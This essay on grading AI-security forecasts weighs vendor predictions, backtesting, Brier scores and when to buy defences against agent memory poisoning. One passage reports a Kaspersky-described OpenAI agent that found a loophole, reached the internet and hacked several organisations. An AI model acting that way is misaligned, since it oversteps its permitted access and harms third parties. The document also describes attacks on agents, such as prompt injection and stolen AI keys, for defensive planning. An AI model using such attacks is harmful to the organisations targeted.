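### Ten predictions for 2026

Outsiders can grade predictions too, if the wording allows it. The ten below are about AI and come from the companies themselves or from round-ups such as TechTarget's *News brief* (2026) and Digital IT News' *2026 Security Predictions*. They aren't a random sample, so the results don't give a success rate for the industry. The grades use evidence published up to December 2026, and later reports could change some of them.

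| Forecaster | Prediction for 2026 | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sean Atkinson, Center for Internet Security | AI continues to dominate the headlines and the security landscape | Met | It did |
| Trend Micro | AI becomes a new point of compromise | Met | Attackers got in through AI systems |
| Palo Alto Networks | Attackers turn AI agents into insiders | Met, if a few cases are enough | TrendAI observed compromised agents |
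| Marcus Sachs, Center for Internet Security | Fully automated attacks become a mainstream threat | Not met | Still rare and unproven |
| Paddy Harrington, Forrester | An agent deployment causes a public breach and leads to dismissals | Impossible to settle | A possible breach, but no evidence either way on dismissals |
| Fortinet | Autonomous AI may carry out whole attacks | Impossible to settle | "May" fits any outcome |
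| Trend Micro | Cybercrime becomes truly industrialised | Impossible to settle | No measure of industrialisation |
| NEC | Fake MCP servers and tools increase | Impossible to settle | No comparable counts for two years |
| IBM | Major incidents expose intellectual property through unapproved AI tools | Impossible to settle | The closest case may not fit |
| An expert in Digital IT News | The first major "memory exhaustion attack" happens between April and June | Impossible to settle | No definition of "major" |

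Atkinson's prediction was the safest. TechTarget said it was already proving true nine days into the year, and in December IT Brew confirmed it almost word for word in the title *In 2026, AI dominated cybersecurity*. A baseline forecast would have given it a probability close to 100%, so its success is only weak evidence of his skill.

Trend Micro's first prediction, from its *Key Takeaways for Business Leaders*, came true on a loose reading. The security firm Kaspersky listed AI as an entry point for attacks in 2026, according to IT-Online's *How AI is driving cybersecurity trends in 2027* (2026). In March, attackers also published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that connects software to AI models, and stole passwords and access keys from people who installed them. But Trend Micro's explanation described attackers manipulating agents, which the LiteLLM attack did not require.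 The evidence for Palo Alto Networks' prediction matches its wording more closely but is less detailed, since Heute only lists compromised agents among the developments that TrendAI had observed.

The best evidence for Sachs's prediction is a case the FBI reported in November. According to IT-Online (2026), a framework called ARTEX took an attacker from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. But one case doesn't make a threat mainstream, and according to DQ Channels' *Fortinet cybersecurity prediction warns of AI agents and trusted access threats*, Fortinet doesn't treat fully autonomous attacks as established. Kaspersky doesn't expect attacks through AI agents to become commonplace until 2027. Sachs could still dispute the grade, because he didn't say how common a threat has to be to count as mainstream.

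Harrington's prediction comes true only if there is a breach and it leads to dismissals. Kaspersky describes an OpenAI agent that found a loophole, reached the internet and hacked into several organisations. Its need for a loophole suggests that it was being tested rather than in ordinary use, but a lenient judge might still count this as the breach. Kaspersky doesn't mention any dismissals, though there may have been some, because employers seldom announce why someone has left. Forrester shouldn't get much credit for predicting the breach alone, since that was the easier part. If a breach had an 80% chance of happening and a 20% chance of leading to dismissals, the whole prediction had only a 16% chance.

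The closest case to the prediction in IBM's *Cybersecurity trends* (2025) was the breach at the software company Vercel. According to Fidelis Security, malware infected a third-party AI tool called Context.ai, and attackers used an employee's access token to reach Vercel's systems and take settings from some customers' projects. It isn't clear whether the tool was unapproved or whether those settings count as intellectual property.

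The Japanese technology company NEC made a prediction about fake MCP servers, which connect to AI agents. Kaspersky found more than 92,000 attacks by May 2026 that used malware disguised as popular AI agents and services. That count doesn't settle whether NEC was right, because those disguises fool people.

The "memory exhaustion" prediction is unusual because it gives a specific quarter. It is about attacks that make computers run out of working memory, not attacks that poison an agent's long-term memory. Fidelis Security's review of January to June doesn't mention a memory exhaustion attack, but one company's review could easily have missed one.

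A company that left out the six unsettled predictions could report three hits out of four, while someone who counted only clear successes would report three out of ten. Neither figure is very informative, because the forecasters worded most of the predictions in a way that made them impossible to score.

### Testing a model on the past

The Cyentia Institute, a research firm that sells estimates of cyber risk, uses a method that leaves less room for generous grading. Its model forecasts how likely an organisation is to have a security incident within a year. In *Backtesting Incident Frequency Forecasts*, Cyentia fitted the same model to data ending in June 2021, June 2022 and June 2023, then compared each forecast with what happened next, a method called backtesting.

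The June 2021 forecast was the most accurate. The June 2022 forecast predicted an increase but underestimated how steep it would be. The June 2023 forecast caught up with the growth but may have started to miss a levelling-off towards the end. In all three cases, the real figures stayed within the model's confidence interval. Cyentia Institute calls this a fairly decent result for a simple model and expects to miss badly at some point.

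Staying within the interval three times is only modest evidence of accuracy, because a very wide interval would contain almost any outcome. Even if each real figure had only an 80% chance of falling inside the interval, all three would do so about half the time. The institute also doesn't compare the model with a baseline, such as assuming next year's rate will be the same as this year's. If the model's data included incidents that became public only later, it had information that a forecaster in June 2022 would have lacked. Still, because the researchers had a curve to compare with the facts, they published a miss that none of the mid-year vendor reviews would have had to admit.

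Memory poisoning has too little history for a test like this, but the hazard rate from earlier techniques can be tested roughly. At the end of 2022, the table of past techniques would have contained gradient-based adversarial images, Rowhammer, Spectre and dependency confusion. Attackers had taken up one of the four in 22.6 technique-years, which gives a rate of about 0.044 a year. Indirect prompt injection, memory poisoning and tool poisoning appeared later and had about 5.1 years between them by the end of 2025. The chance that attackers would take up at least one was therefore

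$$1 - e^{-0.044 \times 5.1} \approx 0.20$$

Attackers did take up indirect prompt injection. This favours the higher starting rates in the memory poisoning forecast, but only slightly, because an event with a 20% chance is not very surprising. The test is also less fair than Cyentia's because the techniques were chosen with hindsight.

### Commercial incentives

Companies that sell defences benefit when customers worry about a threat, and they lose little if it never arrives, because few customers go back to check. Predictions can be closely tied to sales. Pasha's review, for example, promotes Palo Alto Networks' new identity platform in its section on identity and the company's AI product in its outlook for the coming months.

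The same incentive can affect what companies leave out. Fidelis Security, citing the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that thieves collected passwords from about 74,000 Fortinet firewalls. Manky's summary of Fortinet's review doesn't mention this. Fortinet had acknowledged the campaign in June and said attackers were reusing stolen passwords and guessing weak ones, not exploiting a new flaw. A vendor has little reason to predict attacks on its own products, so a buyer should also read its competitors' predictions.

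Analyst firms such as Forrester benefit from predictions that journalists want to quote. Forrester has repeatedly predicted that people would lose their jobs. It forecast the departure of chief executives for 2016, dismissals for 2026 and the removal of a large organisation's leaders for 2027, according to Professional Security's *AI, cyber predictions* (2026). If a prediction has a 10% chance of coming true each year, a firm that repeats it for ten years has a 65% chance of being right at least once. Scoring each year separately would show how often the firm was wrong.

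Luck can also make some companies look skilled. Government Technology's round-up ranks at least 26 prediction reports for 2026. Suppose 26 companies each make six predictions, and every prediction has an even chance of coming true. On average, about three companies will get at least five right by luck alone, and they are the most likely to advertise their records.

Vendors with a commercial interest can still make accurate predictions. They see attacks that nobody else can see, and TrendAI marked two of its own forecasts wrong. But buyers could improve the incentives by asking for probabilities and Brier scores, where lower is better. Someone who believes an attack has a 30% chance of happening can expect a score of 0.21 if they say 30%, and 0.57 if they say 90%. Exaggerating makes the expected score worse, whereas it carries no penalty on a list of hits.

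### Warnings that prevent attacks

Forecasters can reply that their predictions are meant to get people to prepare. The security firm ON2IT, for instance, writes in *Threat Talks Revisited* that "the value is not in being right" but in understanding how changes affected security teams. If a warning leads companies to install defences that stop an attack from spreading, the prediction will look wrong even though it was useful.

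A prediction can fail because customers acted on the warning, but a company that uses this argument to excuse its misses should show that they did. Customers often don't act on warnings. According to Bugcrowd, only 4% of the vendors that signed a voluntary pledge to build more secure products had shown progress after a year. The argument also makes hits harder to boast about, since the spread of a predicted attack may mean that customers ignored the warning.

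The best test is to compare organisations that prepared with those that didn't. Suppose a forecaster warns that 5% of organisations with email-reading assistants will find a planted memory. Out of 1,000 such organisations, 400 respond by making their assistants ask for confirmation before saving anything from an email. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| | Prepared (400) | Unprepared (600) | Overall | If nobody had prepared |
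|---|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | 4 find one (1%) | 36 find one (6%) | 4% | About 6% |
| Second outcome | 4 find one (1%) | 12 find one (2%) | 1.6% | About 2% |

The forecast of 5% is wrong in both cases. In the first, it may have been wrong because people acted on the warning. In the second, it would have been wrong even if everyone had ignored the warning.

The comparison can mislead if the 400 companies were more careful to begin with. An assistant's maker could avoid this by introducing the confirmation prompt for a random half of its customers first. The comparison can also mislead if attackers give up on everyone once many targets are protected, because the unprepared companies would then be safer too. In that case, attempts should have been common before the defence was introduced and fallen afterwards. If there were never any attempts, the absence of attacks can't be credited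 to the warning.

A forecaster who expects people to respond can give two probabilities from the start. For example, the chance of reaching 5% by the end of 2027 might be 20% if fewer than a quarter of these assistants ask for confirmation by June, and 5% otherwise. Only the forecast whose condition is met gets a score, so the forecaster can't decide afterwards whether people listened.

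## Judging a published timeline and deciding when to act

Published timelines hardly ever come with two probabilities and a condition. Most are a sentence or two in a press release, and the reader has to work out what would make them right or wrong. Seven questions help:

1. What event does the author predict, and is it an attack on AI systems or an attack with them?
2. By when? "By 2028" could mean before that year starts or before it ends.
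3. How probable does the author think it is?
4. What is the evidence, and does it show what attackers do or only what they could do?
5. Which past cases resemble it, including those where nothing happened?
6. Who made the forecast, what do they sell, and how did their earlier forecasts turn out?
7. What would prove it wrong, and who would publish that?

If the first or last question has no answer, the reader has to rewrite the forecast before the others are worth asking.

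A forecast can do well on most of these and still be of little use for planning. In *Stolen AI Tokens Are Becoming the New Cloud Skeleton Key*, written for the security vendor AlphaHunt, Wes (2026) gave a 94% probability that by 1 July 2027 at least two public incidents would involve stolen AI keys or session tokens that helped attackers harm an organisation. Two possible cases had already happened. At METR, which tests AI models, attackers got an agent to reveal a key and used about $600,000 worth of credit in three weeks. Unit 42 described another theft that ran up nearly $1 million in charges, but didn't name the victim. The 94% is the product of the probabilities Wes gave that the first case counts (99%) and that the second does (95%).

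The 94% therefore reflects how a judge is likely to treat two past incidents. Wes acknowledges that it doesn't forecast how often such attacks happen. It is also slightly low as an answer to the question, because another incident could still qualify before July. If there is a 50% chance of that, the probability rises to about 97%.

### TrendAI on criminal prices

TrendAI's forecast has a clear deadline and an observable event. According to IT-Online, TrendAI predicts that by the end of 2027 "criminal markets will price compromised systems by their AI access", as they already do with cryptocurrency wallets and cloud accounts. A seller would then ask more for access to a hacked office computer if it held the keys to a paid AI service.

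The motive is easy to see from what the thieves got out of METR's key, but TrendAI's evidence is mostly about opportunity. It found more than 23,000 LiteLLM installations that anyone could reach over the internet, over 3,000 of them with MCP switched on. These counts indicate how much criminals could steal, but not what buyers would pay for it. Voice&Data's *AI infrastructure opens new gateways to cloud compromise* adds that password-stealing malware already collects the settings files of MCP servers and coding assistants. That is more relevant, but it doesn't show what the stolen data would sell for either.

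Read loosely, the forecast may already have come true. Kaspersky's analysts saw adverts related to language models on criminal sites every day in 2026, some for stolen chatbot accounts, according to CNews' *Распространение вредоносных ИИ-инструментов и трансформация методов хактивистов* (2026). But selling an account on its own is different from charging more for a computer because of the account on it. Asking prices can also mislead. The security firm Rapid7 describes the criminal AI market as volatile and full of hype, with some sellers charging inflated prices for repackaged public models.

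TrendAI gives no probability. Heute reported that TrendAI judged a third of its own 2026 forecasts fully correct. A reader who needs a probability could start from that share and go higher because the attackers' motive is so strong.

TrendAI also made a forecast about stolen cloud accounts, which criminals have mostly used to mine cryptocurrency. According to IT-Online, TrendAI "expects" running AI models to overtake mining as the most common way to profit from these accounts, while Voice&Data reports that this "could" happen in 2027. Only the "expects" version can turn out wrong, so anyone who wants to score the forecast would need to check the wording in the original report.

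### Kaspersky on attacks by agents

Kaspersky predicts that attacks "conducted via AI agents" will become commonplace in 2027. The phrase doesn't specify whose agents, but the explanation in IT-Online describes a person setting the goal and supervising the attacker's own agent. The prediction is therefore about attacks that use AI, so a company worried about poisoned memories shouldn't treat 2027 as the date for that threat.

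The best evidence is a single set of attacks on educational organisations in Latin America and Africa. The attackers used CyberStrikeAI, a tool in which a language model plans the steps and issues the commands. CNews' *Горизонт планирования сокращается* (2026) reports that the tool automated the full chain, from reconnaissance to control of the domain, the system that manages a network's accounts. Centrum.cz's *Šéf Kaspersky přiznal omyl* reports that the AI helped with the stages after the first break-in. On either account, the attacks show that the method works but not how common it is.

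A forecast that uses "commonplace" without a threshold might already be true. In a Cisco survey described by Professional Security, nearly all the firms had suffered a disruptive incident in the past year, and 35% involved an AI-related attack. But "AI-related" could include a phishing email that a chatbot wrote. Under a stricter definition, the closest past case is Sachs's forecast in TechTarget that fully automated attacks would be mainstream in 2026. That had not come true by December.

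Investigators also have to recognise an agent's work before they can count it. Kaspersky concluded, partly from comments and emojis in the code, that one group had used AI to write malware. Attackers could delete those clues. A year earlier, the company had predicted that attackers would hide signs of AI involvement, according to Zawya's *Kaspersky shares AI cybersecurity predictions for 2026*. If they do, it will be harder to tell whether the forecast for 2027 has come true.

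In *Как Евгений Касперский оценивает угрозы от ИИ-агентов*, Kaspersky's founder, Eugene Kaspersky, admits that he misjudged how quickly attacks using AI would grow. In 2025 he expected them to grow over the next five years, and he now says that the change took less than two. The forecast as he retells it was too vague to be wrong, because growth within two years is also growth within five, although the graphs he remembers drawing may have been more precise.

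### Koch's three periods

*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) divides its forecast into three periods. In the first six months, phishing becomes more convincing and attackers exploit published flaws faster. Between 6 and 18 months, they use partly autonomous reconnaissance and target companies' AI agents. Between 18 and 36 months, criminal services package agents so that more attackers can run multi-step campaigns.

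Koch, an independent researcher, explains how he chose his sources and where they may mislead, which neither vendor does in its announcement. But his dates are unclear. He calls this a forecast for 2026 to 2028, yet 36 months from publication in May 2026 would end in May 2029. If the 36 months began in January 2026, the first period was nearly over when the paper appeared.

Koch also calls the forecast probabilistic but gives no probabilities, and most of the entries are comparisons with no baseline, such as "more convincing phishing". The entry closest to memory poisoning, about attackers targeting AI agents, covers November 2026 to November 2027 if counted from May. Google and Unit 42 had already found malicious instructions aimed at AI systems by March 2026, so on a loose reading the prediction came true before he published it. His evidence includes the NCSC's assessment, so a reader who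 treats his forecast and that assessment as independent would count the same judgement twice.

### Gartner's two versions

The analyst firm Gartner has worded its forecast in two ways. In October 2024, it predicted that by 2028 a quarter of enterprise breaches would be "traced back to AI agent abuse" by outsiders or malicious insiders (Gartner, 2024). In June 2026, it predicted that a quarter of breaches would come through "agent-based attack surfaces" because of poor machine identities and weak policy controls (Gartner, 2026).

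Both versions use the same percentage and year but describe different events. The first covers disgruntled employees who create agents to do harm, while the second is about weaknesses in the company's own agents. An employee who built an agent to steal files would count under the first but perhaps not under the second. Neither announcement gives a probability, the current share of breaches or the method behind the 25%.

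A quarter of breaches would be a very large share, more than the 22% in which Verizon found abused credentials. An attacker may use a stolen password to take over an agent, so the same breach can count in both categories, which makes 25% somewhat easier to reach.

Gartner has been more precise elsewhere. In April, Gartner (2026) forecast that 25% of companies' generative AI applications would have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9% in 2025. Anyone judging this forecast would need a definition of "minor", but it does include a starting level. In March, Gartner (2026) forecast that incidents involving custom-built AI applications would take up half of all incident response work by 2028. Those incidents could still be far fewer than half of the total. If 10 incidents out of 100 involve such applications, and each takes nine times as much work as any other, they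 account for half the work.

### Questions that someone could settle

The table suggests how to settle each forecast. The thresholds are judgements, except for Gartner's 25%.

| Forecast | Can anyone settle it as worded? | A version with a clear test |
|---|---|---|
| TrendAI | Nearly, with access to the markets | In December 2027, sellers on three named markets ask at least 10% more for hacked company computers with AI access than for similar ones without |
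| Kaspersky | No, "commonplace" has no threshold | A named investigation firm finds that attackers' agents chose and carried out most steps in at least 10% of its cases from the second half of 2027 |
| Koch | No, most entries lack a starting level | Between November 2026 and November 2027, at least three unrelated criminal attacks on companies' AI agents become public |
| Gartner | No, the event has changed and neither version names a source | A named annual report traces at least 25% of breaches in 2028 to attackers' misuse of companies' AI agents |

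Another company that monitors criminal markets could judge TrendAI's forecast. Gartner's needs a breach report that treats agents as a separate category.

### When the date matters

Sometimes a team can act without settling an argument about dates. Suppose a control costs $50,000 and would prevent a loss of $1 million. The control is worth buying if the chance of that loss is above 5%. If one person puts the chance at 22% and another at 39% (the one-year and two-year figures from the earlier hazard-rate example), both should buy it.

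But the figures in that example were probabilities that attackers would take up a technique, and the company loses money only if they also succeed against it. If attackers who take up the technique have a 10% chance of succeeding against the company, the figures fall to 2.2% and 3.9%, and neither person should buy. If the chance is 15%, they become 3.3% and about 5.9%, and only the person with the higher estimate should buy.

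Few controls stop every attack. If $p$ is the company's own chance of the loss without the control, $e$ the share of that risk the control removes, $L$ the loss and $C$ the cost, the control pays when

$$p > \frac{C}{eL}$$

The table treats 22% and 39% as the company's own chance of losing $1 million.

| Share of risk removed | Break-even probability | At 22% | At 39% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | Buy | Buy |
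| 50% | 10% | Buy | Buy |
| 20% | 25% | Don't buy | Buy |
| 10% | 50% | Don't buy | Don't buy |

The effectiveness of some controls is as uncertain as the threat. An assistant could ask for confirmation before it saves anything from an email, but Kaspersky warns in CNews that frequent requests lead to fatigue and mistakes. A confirmation prompt that stops 80% of planted entries in its first month may stop far fewer a year later. The same control might also prevent other losses. If it worked equally well against ordinary prompt injections that carried a separate 3% chance of losing $1 million, the break-even probability for memory poisoning would drop by three percentage points.

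A control also can't prevent a loss that happens before the control is ready. The team with the email assistant can have its control ready by the end of January 2027, or by the end of September if it uses next year's budget. Suppose the team estimates its own chance of losing $1 million at 1% by the end of January, 4% by the end of September and 12% by the end of 2028, and that the control removes 80% of the risk from the day it is ready.

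| Control ready | Risk still to come | Expected loss prevented | Left after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of January | 11 points | $88,000 | $38,000 |
| End of September | 8 points | $64,000 | $14,000 |

Waiting costs the team $24,000, far more than the $2,000 it could earn by keeping $50,000 in the bank for eight months at 6% a year. If all 12 points of risk came after September, waiting would cost nothing. Two forecasters who agree on a 12% risk by the end of 2028 could therefore give the team opposite advice about this year's budget.

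### Paying to keep the choice open

Waiting can be worthwhile if the team expects to learn something. Suppose there is a 30% chance that criminals take up memory poisoning, in which case the company has a 20% chance of losing $1 million. If they don't, it loses nothing. Buying the control at once would prevent an expected loss of

$$0.3 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 = \$48{,}000$$

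which is slightly less than it costs.

Now suppose the team waits and buys the control only if criminals do take up the technique. If 15 of the 20 points of risk are still to come when the control is ready, it prevents an expected $120,000 in losses and costs $50,000, a net gain of $70,000. There is a 30% chance of needing it, so this plan is worth $21,000 on average. But if most of the damage comes early and only five points remain, the control prevents an expected $40,000, which is less than it costs, and the team would be better off not buying it.

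Preparation may solve this problem. For $5,000, the team might choose and test the control in advance, which would leave $45,000 to pay and let it install the control while 15 points of risk remained. The plan would then be worth

$$0.3 \times (\$120{,}000 - \$45{,}000) - \$5{,}000 = \$17{,}500$$

In this example, preparing is better than either buying at once or waiting unprepared.

### Acting on indicators instead of a date

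To follow such a plan, the team has to decide beforehand which changes to watch for. A leading indicator is an observable change that tends to come before wide use of a technique. The table gives five leading indicators for memory poisoning, with thresholds that might suit one company. The indicators start with the company's own exposure and then roughly follow the scale of stages.

| Indicator | Threshold | Response |
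|---|---|---|
| Wider use of agents with memory | A quarter of staff have an assistant that reads outside email, or any assistant is about to get permission to make payments | Require a person's approval for payments and changed addresses |
| Success in the company's own tests | At least 5 of 50 harmless test emails change what the assistant does in a later session | Stop automatic saving from email until a fix passes the same test |
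| A packaged tool | Someone offers a kit for planting memories, and independent researchers confirm that it works on a current product | Install the prepared control within two weeks |
| A confirmed criminal case | A victim or investigator publishes evidence of a memory planted for theft, fraud, spying or sabotage | Install the control if it isn't in place, and search stored memories for similar entries |
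| A hostile entry in the company's own systems | One entry | Remove it, check everything the assistant has done since it appeared, and inspect other users' memories |

The first two don't depend on criminals revealing themselves. The first requires the company to have a list of its agents. Kaspersky recommends recording how autonomous each one is, whether it can access confidential data, and whether it combines private information with untrusted content.

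Fifty test emails are enough to find a serious weakness if five or more successes count as an alarm. If 20% of such emails would work on the assistant, at least five of the 50 will succeed about 98% of the time. If only 5% would work, at least five will succeed about 10% of the time.

An advert alone shouldn't count as a packaged tool. Manky (2026), in *AI, trusted access, criminal services are changing the outlook for defenders*, notes that what criminals advertise doesn't always become a reliable service, and Rapid7 found that many AI services on criminal markets were short-lived or deceptive. Waiting for researchers to confirm that a kit works will take some time, but it prevents the team from spending $45,000 in response to a scam aimed at other criminals.

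The indicator also has to match the attack route. Malware that collects agents' settings files is a warning about stolen keys, not poisoned emails, so the right response is to replace the keys and watch for unusual spending.

### If the warning comes too late

A company that waits for a confirmed criminal case before responding may be too late. Koch concedes that public reporting lags behind attackers and may miss covert use. If criminals start in March, the first case becomes public in September, and the company needs another four months to respond, it will have been exposed for ten months.

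Four months may be optimistic. Koch's roadmap schedules work on agents for days 90 to 180, after more urgent jobs such as email security and backups. That work includes listing the company's agents, restricting their tools and requiring approval for their actions. A company that had already done it and could install its control in two weeks would cut its exposure only to about six and a half months, because six months passed before anyone published the case.

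The cost of a late warning depends on the risk in each month of exposure. At 0.1% a month, ten months of exposure carry a 1% chance of losing $1 million, an average loss of $10,000. At 2% a month, the chance rises to about 18% and the average loss to $183,000, and the team would have done better to buy the control without waiting.

Acting on earlier signs gives more time but leads to more false alarms. Of the seven techniques in the earlier reference class, attackers had adopted two by the end of the count. A company that spent $50,000 after every laboratory demonstration would have spent $350,000 to prepare for those two. It makes more sense to respond to early signs with cheap measures that are easy to reverse, such as a test or a changed setting, and to keep expensive ones for stronger evidence.

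The team also needs to set a date to decide again even if no indicator has appeared, because the absence of indicators is only weak evidence of safety. If it needs four months to install its defences, it could review the decision at the end of May 2027 and still finish by the end of September. At the review, the team should mainly check whether the possible loss has changed. If the assistant has started paying invoices and the company could lose $3 million instead of $1 million, a $50,000 control that removes 80% of the risk breaks even at an attack probability of about 2% instead of 6.25%.
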